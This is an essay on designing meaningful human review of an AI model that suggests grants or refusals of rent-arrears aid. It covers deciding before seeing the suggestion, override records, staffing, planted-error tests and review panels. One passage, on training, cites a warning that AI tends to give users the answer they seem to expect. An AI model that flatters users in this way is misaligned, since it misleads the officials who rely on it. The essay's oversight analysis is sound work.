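Automatic grants create another difficulty under French law, which bars a program from using sensitive data to make a fully automated decision. A tenant whose application depends on her disability would have to wait for an official, while her neighbour could get his money the same day.

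The most cautious choice is to automate only the bound steps. The program checks the address, adds up the income and looks for earlier payments, and an official decides everything else. These steps have right answers, which she can check against the documents. If the program finds an income above the ceiling, it passes the file to her with the payslips instead of refusing the application. But the fund saves less time and gets no advice on the harder question, where the model might sometimes detect something the official missed.

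France's administrative courts are stricter still. Their AI charter, which the Conseil d'État issued in December 2025, forbids judges and staff to use AI to establish facts, apply a rule to a case or propose an outcome. The courts may build their own tools only for preparatory tasks that cannot affect the result. A program that works out an applicant's income would fail this test, although adding up payslips by hand would do little to protect applicants. The charter binds only the courts and excludes high-risk systems, so it is only an analogy for a housing fund.

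The fund would probably do best to automate the bound steps and have an official decide every application. It can still test the model's suggestions, provided the official sees them only after forming her own view. After a year, it will have much better evidence on whether automatic grants would be safe.

### What the official sees, and when

Suppose a waiter who owes two months' rent applies for help. The official first sees his application, his letter and the income the program has calculated, with a link to each payslip. In the letter, the waiter explains that the restaurant cut his hours over the winter and will restore them in May. His employer has confirmed this. The official provisionally decides to pay the arrears and notes why.

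The program displays its suggestion only at this point. It suggests refusing, because people with falling incomes in the old files often got into arrears again. The official can compare this with the employer's letter, which the model did not take into account, and she keeps to her decision.

In experiments, people who decided before seeing advice were less likely to follow it when it was wrong, but also when it was right. The Conseil d'État's charter recommends deciding first to guard against the anchoring that arises when people check a ready-made text instead of writing their own.

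The provisional decision is also useful evidence, because after the SCHUFA judgment a court may want to know how far a suggestion determined the result. If the fund keeps the official's provisional decision, the program's suggestion and her final decision, it can show how often she changed her mind and in which direction. Officials could undermine this evidence by clicking any provisional answer just to see the suggestion, so the fund should ask for a short reason for the provisional decision too.

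Sometimes the program should suggest nothing. *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives the example of a welfare system that finds conflicting income records or undocumented hardship. The system should alert a person and, if necessary, hand over the case. The housing program could show the official that the waiter's tax record and payslips differ by €300 a month, and leave her to find out why.

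The EDPS also recommends showing a system's confidence level for its result, but such displays made no significant difference across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined. The fund could leave them out until it has tested them on its own officials.

### Giving reasons and overriding the program

Overriding a suggestion should take no more effort than approving it. In both cases, the fund should ask the official for a sentence or two that mentions a fact in the file, such as "The employer has confirmed full hours from May." Citing the system's recommendation is not enough. Applicants who are refused also need a fuller explanation, whether or not the program recommended refusal.

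A program can turn the official's reasons into a letter, but it should not supply the reasons or send the letter by itself. LOTI quotes the British government's voluntary *AI Playbook*, which recommends that a person review the action before generative AI sends an email or changes a record.

The official overrides the program by selecting a different outcome, and she does not need a superior's permission. The software records the time, the program's suggestion, her decision and her reason. The ICO, the British regulator, also expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them (*Human review*, part of its audit toolkit).

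Officials have to be able to use their power to override in practice. In Polish job centres, according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) writes that an override provides little assurance if an organisation discourages it in practice or leaves no time for it. Tom Crick is a chief scientific adviser in the British government but was writing in a personal capacity.

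Requiring a supervisor's approval does not always deter officials from disagreeing with a program. Allegheny County's staff needed such approval to depart from high scores, yet they often did so. A supervisor can also stop an official who is prejudiced or who gives money to everybody. The housing fund can get most of this protection without penalising disagreement. It could require a second signature for every payment above €1,000, whatever the program suggested, and have a team leader reread equal numbers of approvals and overrides each month.

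The supplier should not retrain the model on overrides that nobody has checked. The ICO warns that human reviewers can introduce errors into a system. If one official distrusts restaurant workers and regularly refuses them, the retrained model may learn to suggest refusing them too.

Without such records, even a careful authority may be unable to prove that its officials make the decisions. The Dutch data protection authority raised this concern with the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst. It found that people were not always meaningfully involved after a system had selected a file, or that the Belastingdienst could not yet show that they were.

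### How a savings target can undo the safeguard

Each of the three officials works 1,500 hours a year. Together they have 4,500 hours for 12,000 files, or 22.5 minutes per file. In that time, an official has to read the application, ring the landlord if necessary, decide and write her reasons.

Suppose the program saves five minutes per file because she no longer types in payslips. That is 1,000 hours a year, or two-thirds of a post. The fund could keep all three officials and use the time for closer reading and more phone calls. It could instead cut two-thirds of a post without making the remaining work more hurried.

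Suppose the director has promised to cut two posts. The one remaining official has 1,500 hours for 12,000 files, or 7.5 minutes per file. The program has reduced the work on each file from 22.5 to 17.5 minutes, so she is still ten minutes short on every one. To justify the cut, the program would have to save 15 minutes per file, three times what it saves now.

The rules still require the official to decide first and give reasons, and she may still override the program whenever she likes. But if she spends ten minutes on the phone to the waiter's employer, she has no time for the next applicant. She will probably start entering whatever provisional decision she expects the program to suggest, because agreeing with it is quicker.

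A director may not notice this, because the fund will still decide 12,000 applications a year. Eichler (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warns that a single productivity estimate can reshape workforce planning for thousands of officers. The institute found that most studies of AI in public services cover only time or money saved and omit matters such as service quality. In Robodebt, according to EDPS, performance targets prioritised the number of debt notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed the notices without reviewing them properly.

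The fund should therefore time a sample of careful decisions before it promises any savings. If each takes 17.5 minutes with the program, 12,000 files need 3,500 hours, or two and a third posts. The director can publish this figure and recalculate it when the number of applications rises. At 15,000 applications, the fund would need almost three officials again, even with the program.

The law may do little to prevent the cut. LOTI notes that British councils used to have an incentive to involve people before a decision, because the general ban on fully automated decisions then didn't apply. The 2025 Act removed most of that incentive. A council under pressure to save money could now lawfully drop the human step in many cases and offer review afterwards, which would at least be more honest than paying one official to approve 12,000 files.

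### Testing the review with planted errors

The fund can plant mistakes to test whether its officials catch them. The Dutch data protection authority recommended this in a 2025 draft, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator seeks input on meaningful human intervention in algorithmic decisions*. Organisations would give reviewers misleading data or results, record how often the reviewers rejected them, and adjust the process accordingly. The ICO suggests a similar exercise, which it calls "mystery shopping".

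Over a year, the fund adds 60 test files to the officials' normal work, 20 for each official. Each file contains a mistake by the program, and the fund knows the right answer. In one file, the program has counted a loan as income. In another, it has overlooked a letter in which the landlord agrees to drop an eviction. For questions of judgement, the fund could ask three experienced officials from elsewhere to decide the file separately, and use the file only if they agree.

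The officials catch 33 of the 60 mistakes, so their detection rate is 55 per cent. Sixty files are a small sample, and the usual approximation for a 95 per cent confidence interval is:

- 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 60) = 0.55 ± 0.126

The true rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 68 per cent. If the fund's target were 80 per cent, it could safely conclude that the officials had missed it, but it could not tell if the target were 60 per cent. The fund would need four times as many test files to halve the width of the interval.

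The same uncertainty makes it hard to measure progress. If the officials catch 39 mistakes the following year, their rate rises to 65 per cent, but that ten-point rise could easily be chance. Figures for one person are even less reliable. If an official catches 11 of 20 mistakes, the interval for her rate runs from about 33 to 77 per cent, so the fund could not fairly rank or discipline her on that figure.

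The average can also hide the most important result. Suppose the program wrongly suggested a grant in 30 of the test files and a refusal in the other 30, and the officials caught 24 of the wrong grants but only nine of the wrong refusals. Their overall rate would be 55 per cent, but they would be protecting the fund's money quite well and the applicants badly.

The fund has to run these tests without harming anyone. It is safest to use invented applicants or old files with all identifying details removed. The software must block every payment and letter from a test file, and at least two people should hold the list of test files in case one is away. If the fund plants a mistake in a live case, a colleague must check the result before it takes effect. The fund should exclude anyone facing imminent eviction from these live tests, because even an afternoon's delay could matter.

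The officials also need protection. The fund should tell them and their unions that it runs tests, though not when, and promise not to punish anyone for missing a planted mistake. After each test, it should show them what they missed. According to PPC Land, the Dutch draft also warned organisations not to shift responsibility onto the reviewer. Planting mistakes in the program's output is also better than planting forged documents in the application, because officials who keep finding forgeries may start to distrust real applicants.

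Officials who know about the tests may look more carefully, which is welcome, but they may also learn to recognise the test files. Planted mistakes can also be easier to spot than real ones. The fund should therefore copy the kinds of error it has found in past complaints and audits, and treat the result as a rough estimate. Sixty test files at 22.5 minutes each take 22.5 hours, which is only half a per cent of the officials' working time.

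### Training, contact and a panel with power

The EDPS paper describes a scale used in the Basque Country to assess the risk of severe violence between partners. Police officers and judges reportedly often lacked the training to interpret its scores. LOTI argues that British organisations have an active duty to train the people who review automated decisions and to check the quality of their work.

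General courses on AI are unlikely to be enough, since 20 hours of training did not fully protect the doctors in Qazi's trial. In experiments, telling people the right answers helped more. The housing officials could meet for an hour each month to discuss mistakes from the tests and from real complaints. They should also learn how a chatbot can mislead them. The Conseil d'État's charter warns that AI tends to give the answer a user seems to expect, so an official who asks why she should refuse the waiter will get reasons for refusing him. The charter also prohibits pasting confidential documents into outside AI systems, and the same rule would be sensible for tenants' letters.

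Each letter should give the name and telephone number of an official who can reopen the file, as well as the formal routes of appeal, so that applicants can reach someone who can help. LOTI holds that there must always be a person who can control an automated process, explain what happened and answer residents directly. It also reports that an Austrian court listed signs that a decision is not solely automated, including discussing the outcome with the person affected, training advisers to make independent assessments, keeping records and offering an independent review.

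Whoever answers the telephone has to recognise what a caller is asking for. LOTI notes that under British law, a resident who tells a council that a result is wrong may be making a formal request for review or an objection. If the housing fund treats the waiter's complaint as customer feedback, he could lose the chance to have his case reconsidered.

A panel can look for patterns that no single official or applicant would notice. The Conseil d'État's 2022 study describes a "human guarantee college" that a French dental health association tried out for a tool that analyses images. The college brings together health institutions, patients and the company that designed the tool, with independent dentists as advisers. It meets every three months to check results, chosen at random or because someone has reported a problem, and to consider whether the tool needs correcting.

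The housing fund could set up a similar panel with an official, a lawyer, a data specialist, a union representative and two members of tenants' associations. The supplier could answer questions but should not vote on its own product. Each quarter, the panel would read a random sample of files and all the complaints, and compare how different groups of applicants fared.

Such a panel is of little use if nobody has to listen to it. In 2020, the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm that gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The housing panel should be able to suspend the program's suggestions until the director has answered its concerns in writing.

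### When the program breaks down

The fund receives about 48 applications per working day. Three officials working six hours each can decide all 48 by hand, at 22.5 minutes per file, so they can continue without the program if it fails for two weeks.

If the fund has cut two posts, the remaining official can decide only 16 files a day by hand. After ten working days, 320 people are waiting, some with eviction dates. A continuity plan that only returns her to paper cannot solve this. The fund would also need an agreement to borrow staff, a rule for choosing urgent cases and someone who still knows how to do the work.

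The ICO suggests agreeing in advance how long an alternative arrangement will last while developers repair the system. It also suggests falling back on manual or mixed processing if the service fails, and on manual reviews if results drop below an acceptable level. A program that gets many incomes wrong can be more dangerous than one that has stopped, because people may not notice the errors.

Officials also need to practise their skills. The Conseil d'État's charter requires the courts to keep the ability to perform tasks by hand. Officials who always decide before seeing a suggestion will keep practising their judgement, but they may forget how to work out an irregular income. The fund can have them handle 600 randomly chosen files a year entirely without the program. This takes about 50 extra hours and also provides a comparison group to show how good the service would be without the program.

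These measures take time. If each of the three officials trains for 60 hours a year and together they answer 1,200 ten-minute calls, training and calls take 380 hours. The tests and the manual files bring the total to about 450 hours. The program saves 1,000 hours, so the fund has time for the safeguards unless it has already used the whole saving to cut posts.

### Which measures have evidence behind them?

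Much of this appears in official guidance. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's final guidance of July 2025, as summarised in Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, calls for manageable workloads, real authority to override, training and continuous monitoring. But agreement between regulators is not independent confirmation, since the Dutch authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) drew on earlier guidelines, as well as scientific literature, some court decisions and its staff's knowledge. None of this shows what happens to applicants when an office follows the advice.

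| Measure | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the suggestion | Experiments found less agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice |
| Telling officials the right answer afterwards | Experiments found better performance |
| Justifying approvals as well as overrides | An experiment with students found fewer errors |
| Giving officials information of their own | Allegheny's staff resisted faulty scores, but other things about the office may explain this |
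| Allowing enough time | A short experiment and several failures in real offices support it, but nobody has established how many minutes are enough |
| Overriding without permission | Plausible, though Allegheny's staff often disagreed despite needing approval |
| Planting errors | Measures how many mistakes officials catch, but may not make them catch more |
| Mixed panels | Plausible, with no published results from the dental experiment in the 2022 study |
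| Regular work without the program | Plausible, because pilots lose skills they do not use |

The measures with little evidence behind them are not necessarily worse, and some are worthwhile for other reasons. For example, the fund needs officials who can work by hand during a breakdown, whether or not this improves their decisions on other days. But an authority should not claim that a panel or a training course makes a poor program safe.

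### The yearly review

At the end of the year, the director has to decide whether to continue, and he should have set the targets for that decision beforehand. The ICO expects organisations to document their sample sizes, their target accuracy and the error rate they will tolerate, and to report the results to senior managers. Without fixed targets, a director who has already paid for the program could call almost any result acceptable.

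Suppose an audit finds that 4 per cent of the program's suggestions are wrong, or 480 a year. If officials catch 55 per cent of these, as they did in the tests, 216 wrong decisions remain. Because the detection rate is uncertain, the number could be from about 155 to 275. The officials also wrongly overturn 1 per cent of the correct suggestions, which adds about 115 wrong decisions and brings the total to roughly 330. That is fewer than the 480 the program would make alone, but the officials still miss too many of its errors.

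Given this result, the fund should redesign the process, especially because the officials caught so few of the wrong refusals. It might display the applicant's letter next to the suggestion, give officials more time for refusals or have a second person read the refusals. It should then repeat the tests and, if the officials still catch only nine of 30 wrong refusals, stop suggesting refusals.

Full automation would be worth considering if officials made the results worse. If they wrongly overturned 3 per cent of the correct suggestions instead of 1 per cent, the total would rise to about 560 wrong decisions, more than the 480 the program would make alone. Even then, the fund should automate only steps with a right answer, and only if the program makes fewer serious mistakes for every group of applicants and the law allows it. For example, it might let the program confirm that an income is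 below the ceiling or grant a standard deposit automatically. Someone would still have to check samples and decide appeals. A lower total of wrong decisions would not justify letting the program refuse the waiter, because whether a payment will secure his home is a matter of judgement.

The fund should withdraw the program if applicants would be better off without it. The Conseil d'État's 2022 study offers a reasonable minimum, which is that a public AI system must not make the service worse. Suppose the panel rereads the 600 manual files and finds 12 wrong decisions, or 2 per cent, compared with about 2.8 per cent when officials use the program. The difference suggests that the program may be making decisions worse, but 12 mistakes are too few to rule out chance, so the fund should compare more files before it withdraws the program permanently. It should not wait for more data if the program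 is making serious mistakes that nobody can explain or correct.

An authority would repeat a mistake made with IBM's Watson for Oncology if it kept a bad program because officials were there to check it. Watson recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in several cases. According to EDPS, its providers had assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge the system.
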